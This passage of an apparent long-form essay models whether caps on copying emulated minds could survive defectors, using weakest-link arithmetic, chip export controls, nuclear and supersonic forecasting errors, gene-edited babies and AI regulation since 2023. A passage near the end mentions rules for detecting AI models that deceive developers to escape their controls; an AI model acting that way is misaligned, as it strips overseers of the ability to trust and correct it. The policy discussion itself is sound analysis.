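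Plan A's name was meant partly to signal that the plan was a recommendation, and Axios' *First look* (2026) presented it as a prescription for slowing down. This is some evidence that coverage of a text is more likely to preserve a condition stated in the title than one stated in the body.

### The regime nobody modelled

Comparing two regimes can mislead if a third is worse than both. *Plan A, by AI-2040* quotes Tom Davidson, who worries about a deal that holds for some years and then collapses. Plan A lets countries keep adding computing power while they restrain AI research. If the deal broke down, a race with that extra hardware could be faster and more dangerous than a race with no prior deal.

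Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% in an ordinary race, 2% if a deal holds and 40% if a deal collapses. Someone who modelled only the first two regimes would conclude that the deal cuts the risk by four fifths. But if the deal has a 30% chance of collapsing, the overall risk with a deal is 13.4%, which is higher than the risk in a race. The deal reduces the risk only if its chance of collapse is below about 21%.

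The reviewer doubts that a faster race must be more dangerous. Researchers would learn more about alignment while the deal lasted, so they would start the race better prepared. That could lower the 40% considerably. At 15%, the deal would be worthwhile unless its chance of collapse exceeded about 62%. Either way, the answer depends on what happens when coordination collapses into a race, a regime that a choice between competition and coordination leaves out.

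Modellers can add a collapsed deal to the list once someone has thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish events that have happened, events that people have imagined but not seen, and events that nobody has yet imagined. Weights on competition and coordination leave out the last kind unless the modeller defines the two regimes broadly enough to include everything, which makes them too vague to model. A practical compromise is to reserve some probability for "neither" and report how much the conclusion could change if "neither" turned out badly. If "neither" gets 0.1, the total probability of any outcome is uncertain by up to 0.1, even when w is fixed.

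### When the regime changes everything else

The simple procedure changes one political assumption and holds the other inputs fixed, but whatever causes a regime may also affect the results. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the United States agrees to regulate AI jointly with China only after several alarming events convince its government that the situation is getting out of control. Similarly, in one of CFG's endings, the United States, the European Union and China hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing powerful AI models after a wave of automated hacking causes billions of dollars of damage.

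If caps on copying come about in the same way, a model that adds a cap to an otherwise peaceful em economy describes an unlikely world. Suppose governments agree to the 20,000 limit only after a disaster halves what clients can spend on contract lawyers. The wage in the coordination regime is then $62,500. A modeller who had the cap right but left spending unchanged would estimate $125,000, twice the correct figure.

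If agreements usually follow disasters, worlds with agreements will on average have suffered more, but this doesn't mean the agreements did the damage. People in hospital are likewise sicker on average than people at home. To find out what a cap would achieve, modellers should hold history fixed up to the moment of decision and then vary the decision, as *AI 2027* does with its two endings. A forecast of what a capped world will probably be like should include whatever persuaded people to adopt the cap. The two questions need separate runs, and a published result should make clear which one it answers.

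Climate modellers have met a version of this problem. One of their five storylines describes a world of nationalism and regional rivalry, with slow technological progress and little cooperation. When modelling teams tried to combine it with the policies needed to keep warming below about 2°C, they found no workable solution in any of their models, so their published grid of storylines and targets has gaps. An em modeller might have to leave similar gaps, because a world in which rival states double their economies every month may have no believable route to a cap on copying, even if the cap is easy to add to the wage formula.

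## Is one defector enough to bring competition back?

People who doubt that rival states could ever cap copying tend to have the same worry: every capable state would have to keep to the cap, and a single one could break it. This is the weakest-link argument. Hanson relied on it in 1994 when he predicted that a ban on uploads would only delay them. It has four premises:

1. A practice gives whoever adopts it an advantage over those who don't.
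2. At least one actor will be able and willing to adopt it, whatever the others have agreed.
3. Nobody will stop that actor before its advantage has grown large.
4. Once the advantage is large, everyone else must adopt the practice too, or lose ground until their own rules no longer matter.

If all four premises are true, one capable actor abandoning restraint is enough to restore competition, just as one lasting world order would be enough to end it. This conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

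The name recalls a result about public goods, the benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual contributions to a public good need not simply add up. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, so each member has a veto. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the rule as

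X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount that everyone receives. If the landowners on an island each build one stretch of a sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the opposite, best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success serves everybody.

Restraint on copying fits the weakest-link rule if all that matters is whether anyone, anywhere, makes a million copies of a lawyer. But the incentives are different, because a city that breaks a cap on copying makes money, while a landowner who neglects the wall floods their own fields. The landowner's loss is why theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*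 strongly confirmed this prediction.

Suppose that each state gains 10 from worldwide restraint but loses 3 by complying, and that a single defection ends the restraint. If all the others comply, a state gets 7 by complying and nothing by defecting, so it complies. It would still comply if defecting brought a private gain of 5, but it would defect for a gain of 20. Every state therefore has a veto, but how likely it is to use it depends on how much it would gain by defecting.

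### How likely everyone is to comply

The world has about 195 states. If each has a 0.99 chance of complying with a cap, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 0.14. This is too pessimistic if most states couldn't adopt the capped practice anyway. If only five can, the chance is about 0.95. But a cap has to hold year after year. If each of the five has a 0.99 chance of complying in any given year, the cap has only a 0.08 chance of lasting 50 years. For the cap to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each state's yearly risk of defecting would have to be about one in 7,200.

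All these figures are based on states deciding independently, but their decisions have common causes. Regulators copy each other, and one accident can frighten all of them at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a strong consensus forms. Each state complies with probability 0.9999 if it forms and 0.901 if it doesn't. Any one state still complies with probability 0.99, but the chance that all 195 comply rises from 0.14 to 0.88, because nearly all the defections are concentrated in the 10% of cases without a consensus.

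With only five states and a single year, it hardly matters whether states defect independently. The chance that all five comply must lie between 0.95, if no two ever defect together, and 0.99, if they always do. Over 50 years it matters again. If forecasters think every state's yearly risk of defecting is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average risk is still 1%, but the chance that the cap survives is about 0.39 instead of 0.08. Almost all of that 0.39 comes from the case where the risk is 0.1%.

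Connections between states can also weaken a cap. When nobody else is copying lawyers, the first city to do so can sell their work at close to the price under the cap, so the gain from defecting is largest when everyone else complies. A state that expects somebody to defect also has less reason to keep complying. Suppose complying imposes a burden of 3 on a state and brings a benefit of 10 only if all the others comply. Complying is then worthwhile only if the chance that they all do is above 0.3. If there are 194 other states and each independently complies with probability 0.99, that chance is 0.14, so even a state with nothing to gain from copying would stop complying. With four other states, the chance is 0.96.

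Even Barnett has used a version of the weakest-link argument. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes him as writing that an indefinite pause on AI would probably require "a worldwide police state", because it would otherwise fail in the long run. The essay treats it as more likely that regulation will stifle one field while the rest of society carries on as before. Both views could be right over different periods. A few states that mostly want a restriction might keep it for decades without a police state, but a permanent ban would have to survive every change of government in every country capable of developing the technology.

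### What a defector needs

To restore competition, a defector needs the capability to act alone, an advantage large enough to matter, and time before others stop it. These conditions reduce the number of states a modeller has to worry about.

Capability is probably the rarest requirement for a defector at first. A city that wants a million em lawyers needs a brain scan, a trained lawyer to copy and $2 billion worth of hardware a year. If it has to buy the hardware abroad, its suppliers can stop it. But foreign firms can bring their skills, so a country with no brain scientists could become a defector just by passing a permissive law. If that is easy, the number of states that could defect is closer to 195 than to five.

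A single defector can force the others to follow only if its advantage compounds. Suppose a defector with 1% of the world economy adopts a practice that the others abstain from. If the practice makes its economy 10% larger just once, its share rises to about 1.1% and stays there. If the practice adds to its growth every year, its share keeps rising for as long as the others abstain, and they eventually have to adopt the practice too.

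People who write about AI disagree over how much a country would gain by doing without safety rules. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Scott Alexander once put losing an arms race first in a list of reasons to dislike the idea of a slowdown. But a slowdown would set a country back more than safety rules would, and in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* Alexander argued that the effect of such rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, describes the estimate behind this as about $25 million for testing, or 0.1% of the $25 billion for training runs. It objects that no organisation can keep testing separate from the rest of its work, so the rules also slow each round of improvement.

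If the rules slow a laboratory by 0.1%, after a year it is about nine hours behind where it would have been. If the friction slows it by 10%, it is more than five weeks behind. A five-week lag would hardly matter between two economies that grow by a few per cent a year, but if two em cities double every month, the one five weeks behind would be less than half the size of the other.

A defector can sometimes undo its neighbours' rules without outgrowing them. It could lower the wage of contract lawyers everywhere by selling its own lawyers' work abroad, but the neighbours can refuse to buy it. Suppose that clients in the defecting city account for 1% of the $2.5 billion that the world spends on contract lawyers, and that courts elsewhere reject contracts drafted by unlicensed ems. In the city, about 9,600 lawyers earn about $2,600 each. Everywhere else, the 20,000 licensed lawyers share the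 remaining 99% and still earn about $123,750 each, so the defector has restored competition only within its own borders.

Even if clients abroad secretly sent the city a tenth of their spending, the licensed lawyers would earn about $111,000. The barrier would fail if that share kept growing, or if the city became rich enough to force its neighbours to open their markets.

### How fast a defector catches up

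How long that would take depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose that a defector starts with a share s of the world economy and grows at a rate d, while everyone else grows at a rate r. After a time t, the ratio of its economy to the rest of the world's is

(s / (1 − s)) × e^((d − r) × t)

The two are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which gives

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (d − r)

The earlier formula for a permissive city is a special case in which regulation reduces everyone else's growth rate by a fixed fraction. A defector that starts with 1% of the world economy and grows two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world takes about 230 years to catch up with the rest. If its economy doubles every month while the rest of the world barely grows, it takes about seven months.

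| Starting share | 2 points a year faster | 20 points a year faster | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 345 years | 35 years | 10 months |
| 1% | 230 years | 23 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 110 years | 11 years | 3 months |

How quickly a defector catches up depends much less on its starting share than on how much faster it grows. A defector that starts with a hundred times the share of another catches up only about three times as fast.

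Whether one defector is enough therefore depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast the others can act. If they take ten years to agree on a response, a defector with a two-point growth advantage will have gone from 1% of the world economy to 1.2%, and they can still stop it if they want to. If the defector's economy doubles every month and they take six months to respond, its share will already be 39%, and after a year it will be 98%. The formula somewhat overstates the danger because it assumes constant growth rates, while a real defector would run short of energy, chips or customers. But its neighbours might give up their own rules long before it caught up with them.

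Enforcement has a free-rider problem of its own. One strong state may be enough to stop a small defector, so enforcement follows the best-shot rule, under which Harrison and Hirshleifer expected and found the most free riding. Suppose that stopping the defector is worth b to each of n states and costs c to any state that acts. If all of them behave alike and each is unsure what the others will do, they settle where acting and waiting are equally attractive. A state that acts gets b − c, and a state that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, so the chance that all the others wait must be c/b. The chance that nobody acts is then

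(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If acting uses up 30% of the benefit it brings an enforcer, the chance that nobody acts is 9% with two potential enforcers and 22% with five. A single potential enforcer would always act. So a cap on copying may be safer with one powerful state that has its own reasons to enforce it than with five that would each prefer another to do so.

### Australia, China and nuclear power

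Barnett had an early argument about defectors in 2021, in the comments on his essay giving reasons to expect transformative AI to take a long time. A critic wrote that regulators would have no choice but to adopt AI once it was reliable and could do a wide range of work, because any nation that slowed it down would become uncompetitive and any firm that did so would go broke.

Barnett replied that this argument "seems to prove too much". If competitors wiped out everyone who regulated too heavily, there would be no excessive regulation in any field. He thought nuclear power could be ten times cheaper than existing sources if governments regulated it appropriately, yet no country had done so. In his view, this was because the harm from bad rules falls on the firms that have to obey them, so regulators have little reason to respond.

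The critic replied that nuclear power had offered too little gain to test the argument. American reactors with construction costs already paid off produced electricity for $29 a megawatt-hour, compared with $28 for similar gas plants and as little as $31 for solar power. If a tenfold saving were available, the critic argued, China would surely have taken it to reduce its coal pollution, but it had not started building a new nuclear plant since late 2016. Barnett answered that the 2011 Fukushima accident had alarmed China too, and that only 40% of people in a 2017 government survey there supported nuclear power, so Chinese regulators could have made the same mistake as regulators elsewhere. China began building reactors again in 2019, so the pause is poor evidence for either side.

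The critic expected AI to be different, and imagined China banning or overregulating it while Australia allowed it. Australia could use AI to mine places too dangerous for humans, then build factories that could build more factories. Within five to ten years, Australia, with its 25 million people and perhaps a few million immigrant specialists, would have more industrial output than China. China would then have to relax its rules or stop being a superpower.

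This would require extraordinary growth. China's economy is roughly ten times the size of Australia's, and the gap in manufacturing is larger. To close even a tenfold gap in five to ten years, Australia would have to double its output relative to China's every eighteen months to three years. Self-replicating factories might achieve that, but no large economy has come close. China would also have several years to respond.

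One country's use of nuclear power could never have forced the others back into competition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to do without it. For a country with a $4 trillion economy, $20 billion is half of 1% of output. That is expensive, but as long as the yearly loss stays at half of 1%, it doesn't compound, and no rival can use it to overtake the country.

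Barnett's reply therefore counters the critic's original claim that competition removes every costly rule, but not the narrower claim that it removes rules that greatly slow growth. The critic also allowed an exception for regulation so "viral" that it took over in every nation. Hanson describes something similar, in which regulators copy each other across borders. If Australian regulators shared China's fears, Australia would not defect, so nobody would have to stop it.

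### The gene-edited twins

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children, has had a defector. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at chosen places. BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* reports that the experiment was universally condemned and that He received a three-year prison sentence. Fortune's *Gene editing* archive dates a call by scientists for an international moratorium to March 2019 and the sentence to the end of that December. No other scientist has announced such a birth since.

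He Jiankui was able to act alone, and because he kept the work secret, the girls had already been born by the time he announced it. But he had no advantage that could force others to follow him. Two edited babies did not help China's economy, and any benefit from editing would take a generation to appear.

Even a real reproductive advantage would spread slowly. If edited people had 10% more surviving children than everyone else in each 25-year generation, their numbers would grow about 0.4 percentage points a year faster, and they would take about 1,200 years to grow from 1% to half of the population. Editing could spread much faster if parents imitated each other, but no country would have to allow it in order to survive.

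The case is also a better test of defection by individuals than by states. He lived under a government that was willing to stop his work and imprison him, but a defecting government has no such authority above it. China stopped the programme sooner, but about thirteen months passed between the announcement and his sentencing. In that time, an economy that doubled every month would grow from 1% of the world economy to about 99%.

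Commercial interest has grown since 2025. *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2025) reports that Preventive had secured $30 million to study how to make edited babies safely, the largest known investment in the field, although the procedure is illegal in many countries, including the United States. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) notes that neither Preventive nor the start-up Manhattan Genomics had disclosed which diseases it would target, and that the field was still far from clinical use.

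Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 (Undark, 2026), but its co-founder Cathy Tie soon launched another company, Origin Genomics. Tie hopes to get around federal prohibitions through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

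The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that a third company, Bootstrap Bio, could begin trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 and might avoid US regulations there. Honduras would not need the scientific capability to edit embryos, because the company would bring it. A state that few modellers would count as capable could therefore become the weakest link.

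Research has also moved closer to what the rules forbid. In 2026 a team led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, without starting a pregnancy. The team used base editing, a method meant to avoid the damage that CRISPR had caused in earlier attempts. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, said the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" and called the work a gateway to enhancement (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). A company that screens embryos for genetic disorders supported the research.

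Professional bodies are trying to replace informal restraint with firmer limits on heritable genome editing. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), three gene-therapy organisations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium. Smith and Hunt (2026) made the same call again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance.

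Nearly eight years of restraint after a public defection is good evidence that one defector isn't always enough to bring competition back. It is much weaker evidence about ems, because a country loses very little by waiting ten years to allow embryo editing. The start-ups show that even a modest prospect of profit can put pressure on a rule.

### Cutting off the supply of chips

The critic who imagined an AI boom in Australia assumed that most countries would be able to buy as many AI chips as they wanted. The United States has since tried to stop China from doing so by restricting exports of advanced AI chips, beginning in October 2022. But a laboratory that can't import chips may still be able to rent time on them in another country. To prevent that, a government would have to control who uses the chips as well as who buys them.

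Suppose losing access to foreign chips doubled the time a laboratory needed between major releases, from six months to a year. That would be a serious delay, but the laboratory would still be releasing models.

Denying a defector an input such as chips is least effective against the fastest-growing defectors, which would be the most dangerous. Suppose losing its chips halves a defector's growth rate. If it was growing twice as fast as everyone else, it now only matches their pace and never catches up. If it was growing three times as fast, catching up takes four times as long as it would have with the chips. If it was growing ten times as fast, catching up takes only a little over twice as long.

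The US enforces its export controls for its own reasons, and they aren't an example of shared restraint, since American companies can still use the same chips to build stronger models. But states that had agreed to limit ems could use the same method against a defector, particularly if they controlled the chip factories and acted quickly.

Money would work against them, though. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that computing power tends to go to whoever can use it most profitably, wherever the chips are made. If Chinese companies are allowed to automate their factories with AI agents and American companies aren't, the Chinese companies will pay to use the models. For the same reason, a city that allowed free copying could outbid countries that didn't. If clients abroad paid its first few em lawyers close to $125,000 a year, the city could pay about sixty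 times the normal $2,000 for the hardware to run each of them, a price that smugglers would find hard to refuse.

In an online discussion of taxes on AI chips, one participant warned that a new supplier such as Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining chips, could design its own AI chips and sell them in countries without the tax. The participant also thought that even a worldwide tax of 100% would delay advanced AI by only a few months. Such a tax halves the number of chips a given budget can buy, but better hardware and software together were doubling the computing power available to AI more than once a year.

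Another participant saw a better than 10% chance of controls strict enough to cut the largest developers' effective computing power by over 99%. Making up a 99% cut takes nearly seven doublings, which is almost seven years at one doubling a year but less than seven months in an em economy that doubles monthly. A permanent ceiling on the number of chips would limit a defector more than a single cut, because the defector could then grow only by using its existing chips more efficiently. But the ceiling would have to cover every supplier and be in place before the defector had enough chips to build its own factory.

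## How forecasts that left out regulation have fared

Forecasts whose target dates have passed provide a test of Barnett's claim that forecasters underrate regulation. Nuclear power is the natural first case because Barnett cited it, many governments restrict it, and official bodies published detailed forecasts of it for the year 2000.

### Nuclear power in the year 2000

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 government review by Gielecki and Hewlett, compared the forecast with capacity at the time, which was 99 GW. Capacity was still 99 GW in 2003.

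Forecasts for the world were just as inaccurate. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* put the most likely nuclear capacity in 2000 at 3,600 GW. By 1980 the IAEA had cut its forecast by more than half, but it was still far too high. The table compares these forecasts with the outcome.

| Forecast | Area | Forecast for 2000 (GW) | Actual (GW) | Times too high |
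|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | United States | 825–1,500 | about 99 | 8–15 |
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 | about 99 | 9–14 |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 | about 350 | 7–11 |
| Goodman and Krymm, 1975 | World | 3,600 | about 350 | 10 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | 1,030–1,650 | about 350 | 3–5 |

Goodman and Krymm named licensing, safety rules and public attitudes among the constraints on nuclear power, and said that nobody could yet quantify several of them. They also calculated that capacity would reach 5,300 GW if every constraint specific to nuclear power disappeared within ten years. Their main forecast was about a third lower, so in effect it allowed for some restriction. For such constraints alone to explain the outcome, they would have had to cut capacity by 93%.

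### How much of the shortfall was regulation

Weak demand explains a large part of the error. Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters expected electricity use in rich countries to go on growing by 7–8% a year. In the United States it grew by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993, according to Gielecki and Hewlett. Between 1973 and 2000, American demand would have grown by about 520% at 7% a year but only about 116% at 2.9%, so the country needed less than a quarter as much new capacity. Reducing the AEC's 1972 forecast in proportion gives 184 to 335 GW, two to three times the actual figure. Cost, finance and regulation have to account for the rest. This estimate is rough, partly because expensive reactors themselves reduced demand by raising the price of electricity.

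The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined why American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, or 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts for about half of the reactors, difficulty raising money for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 37, the loss of a cost advantage for 18, and state authorities' refusal to approve them for six. They gave more than one reason for many reactors, and never gave changing regulation as the only reason.

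That count probably understates the effect of regulation, because much of the harm from new rules comes through higher costs and longer construction, and a utility that runs out of money as a result may report a financial problem. Weak demand also can't explain why utilities cancelled about 110 GW of nuclear plants but only 23 GW of fossil-fuel plants, though reactors were more exposed to it because they cost more and took longer to build.

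The order of events counts against regulation as the main cause. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that by the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine. At the time, the AEC was trying to speed up approvals and boasted that it had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline.

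In their post *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman add that utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which badly hurt an industry that had to borrow for years before selling any electricity. Koomey and Hultman grant that the rules adopted after the accident raised costs and delayed reactors already under construction, but argue that the other causes together mattered more for new orders.

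Regulation did contribute to the rise in costs. Plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as plants begun ten years earlier. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, trace 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. For the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, they found that about 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 came from safety inspections and similar checks that interrupted the work. Design changes, some made for safety, accounted for roughly another 30%. Most of the rest came from other causes of falling productivity. In one survey, for example, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27% of their unproductive time. Regulation therefore caused at least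 about 30% of the increase for this building, but its exact share is unknown.

The French government strongly supported nuclear power, and the state utility, EDF, did not cancel any reactor orders. EDF's planners still greatly overestimated demand. A table published by Global Chance, a French group of energy analysts, shows that in 1973 the planners forecast electricity consumption of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000. Actual consumption was 430, and France was left with more reactors than it needed.

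A 1972 forecast that allowed only for regulation would therefore still have been much too high. Nuclear power supports the rule that forecasters underrate everything that might slow a technology down, which is broader than Barnett's rule. The difference between the two rules matters for a model of the far future because weak demand and high costs would slow a technology in the competition regime too. If clients wanted fewer contract lawyers than the modeller assumed, fewer ems would be at work, but unrestricted copying would still push the wage down to the cost of a copy.

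### Airliners faster than sound

The forecasts for supersonic airliners left out regulation more openly. Between 1963 and 1971 the US government spent nearly a billion dollars developing one. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud boom in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic route.

*The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written in the 1970s, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms in 1964 by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed for damage such as broken glass. The FAA continued to base many of its market estimates on the assumption that airliners could fly at supersonic speed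 over land. After the supersonic transport project ended, the FAA banned commercial aircraft from making sonic booms over the United States.

The FAA would have made better forecasts if it had expected its own ban, but it was Congress that ended the American airliner, in 1971. Congress mainly had other priorities for the money, and expert testimony that the aircraft was premature and only marginally economic was decisive. The research institute that supplied the market estimates for President Kennedy's original proposal had already found "no economic justification" for the programme. When designers ran into trouble, the planned aircraft's weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and its boom grew louder.

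Officials also overrated competition. They knew that the technology might be premature, but thought they had to respond because Britain and France were building Concorde. By 1969 one of President Nixon's review panels had concluded that the foreign threat was not materialising. Britain and France went ahead anyway, and their airlines flew only 14 Concordes. The United States lost little by dropping out, because Concorde gave its rivals no real advantage.

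Allowing for the ban did not make later forecasts accurate. Around 1980, forecasters who assumed that airliners would fly at supersonic speed only over water still thought an improved model might sell 300 to 500 aircraft, but no manufacturer built one. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that overland flight matters because manufacturers need trial and error to bring costs down. If that is right, the ban itself made supersonic airliners less economical, and regulation deserves more of the blame than the events of 1971 suggest.

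In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. A forecaster who relied on the ban would have been right for about half a century, but that is weak evidence about a much longer period. A rule with a 1% chance of repeal each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand.

### When the expected decline doesn't come

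Nuclear power and supersonic flight are also a biased sample. People remember them because they disappointed, and any list of disappointing technologies will make forecasters look too optimistic. A fair test would include forecasts that were too pessimistic.

Around 1999 the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, expected the world's nuclear capacity to begin a sustained decline by 2002 at the latest, as edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive* reported. World capacity was then 343 GW. By the end of 2006 it had risen 8%, to 370 GW, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007). The error was far smaller than those of the 1970s but had a similar cause, since Worldwatch assumed that a slump would continue, much as the 1972 forecasts had assumed that a boom would.

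That forecast reflected the cost of new reactors as well as regulation. Barnett's forecast about AI is a more direct test, because he specifically predicted regulation and gave his reasons at the time.

### AI since Biden's executive order

In November 2023, Barnett saw President Biden's executive order on AI as a clear sign that society would take the risks seriously. The order, signed on 30 October, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share safety test results. Barnett also pointed to the British government's AI safety summit, hearings in Congress and a public statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction.

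The US federal government moved away from regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AI became far more capable over this period, so by Barnett's account federal rules should have become stricter.

The states did more. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 but signed a narrower one a year later. That law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from that year's tax bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years.

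The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks, try to reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to sixteen months.

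Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Barnett was right that governments would not ignore AI, but wrong to treat the executive order as a lasting commitment, since one election was enough to remove it. He also expected rules to tighten as AI improved. That has happened in some US states and in Europe, though Europe has also considered delays. It has not happened so far in the US federal government, which has authority over most of the leading companies.

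Barnett's most precise forecast gave a 60–90% chance that the US would have sensible rules for detecting deception by AI models before 2035. It has not been resolved yet. California's law partly does this by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them in order to escape their controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But Barnett meant rules that require companies to look for deception, for example by questioning a model under many different conditions or examining its internal workings.

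The lack of such a rule after three years is only weak evidence against Barnett's forecast. Suppose the chance of adoption before 2035 was originally 75%, and the yearly chance stayed constant. Then there was a 68% chance that no rule would be adopted by December 2026, and the chance of adoption before 2035 would still be about 63%. If the yearly chance rises as AI improves, as Barnett expected, three years without a rule are even weaker evidence.

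Barnett argues that models without regulation predict AI too early, but ignoring regulation has so far done almost nothing to make forecasts less accurate. Three years of frequent lawmaking have produced rules on reporting and testing, but very little that would delay the technology. None of these laws limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may develop one, and US export controls on chips leave American companies free to keep developing AI. The AI Futures Project has recently moved its forecasts earlier and now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A treaty or a strict federal law could quickly make forecasts that ignore regulation less accurate.

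### Whether forecasters expect too much change

Barnett's argument relies on the idea of status-quo inertia, which implies that forecasters generally expect too much change. To test this idea, one must first decide whether "no change" means that a quantity stays the same or that it keeps growing at the same rate.

In 1975 the world had 92 GW of nuclear capacity. A forecast of no change by 2000 would have been too low by a factor of nearly four, but Goodman and Krymm's forecast was too high by a factor of ten. The utilities that expected demand to grow by 7% a year assumed that a growth rate that had held for over a decade would continue. The same assumption led to errors in forecasts of total energy use. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that a set of models from the early 1970s all greatly overestimated American energy use in 2000 because they projected forward the habits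 of a time of cheap oil. Only one forecast came close, and its purpose was to show that a future powered by renewable energy was possible.

Predicting a constant level works better for a mature industry. In the mid-2000s the US government forecast that the country's nuclear capacity would rise from 99.2 GW in 2003 to 102.7 GW in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EIA's 20 year forecasts predict fall in nuclear power*. Actual capacity was about 97 GW, so the forecast was only about 6% too high.

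For AI, skilled forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected too little change. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 89 experts predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared the answers with figures from the research group Epoch. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, but by Epoch's estimate the cost had already reached $60 million in 2023.

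The two groups also expected much slower growth after that. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending on the largest training run would rise by 6–11% a year until 2050, and the experts' forecasts implied 6–20%. Epoch, which extrapolated past trends, used 34–91%. The forecasters' teams wrote that training costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that suitable text was running short. They expected obstacles to end the trend, an expectation that would have been right about reactors in 1972.

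These two mistakes don't cancel out or establish a general rule. The tournament had 169 forecasters, but they were all predicting one number, had read many of the same articles, and had discussed the question in teams. Likewise, a dozen energy models that share an assumption about oil prices provide hardly more evidence than one.

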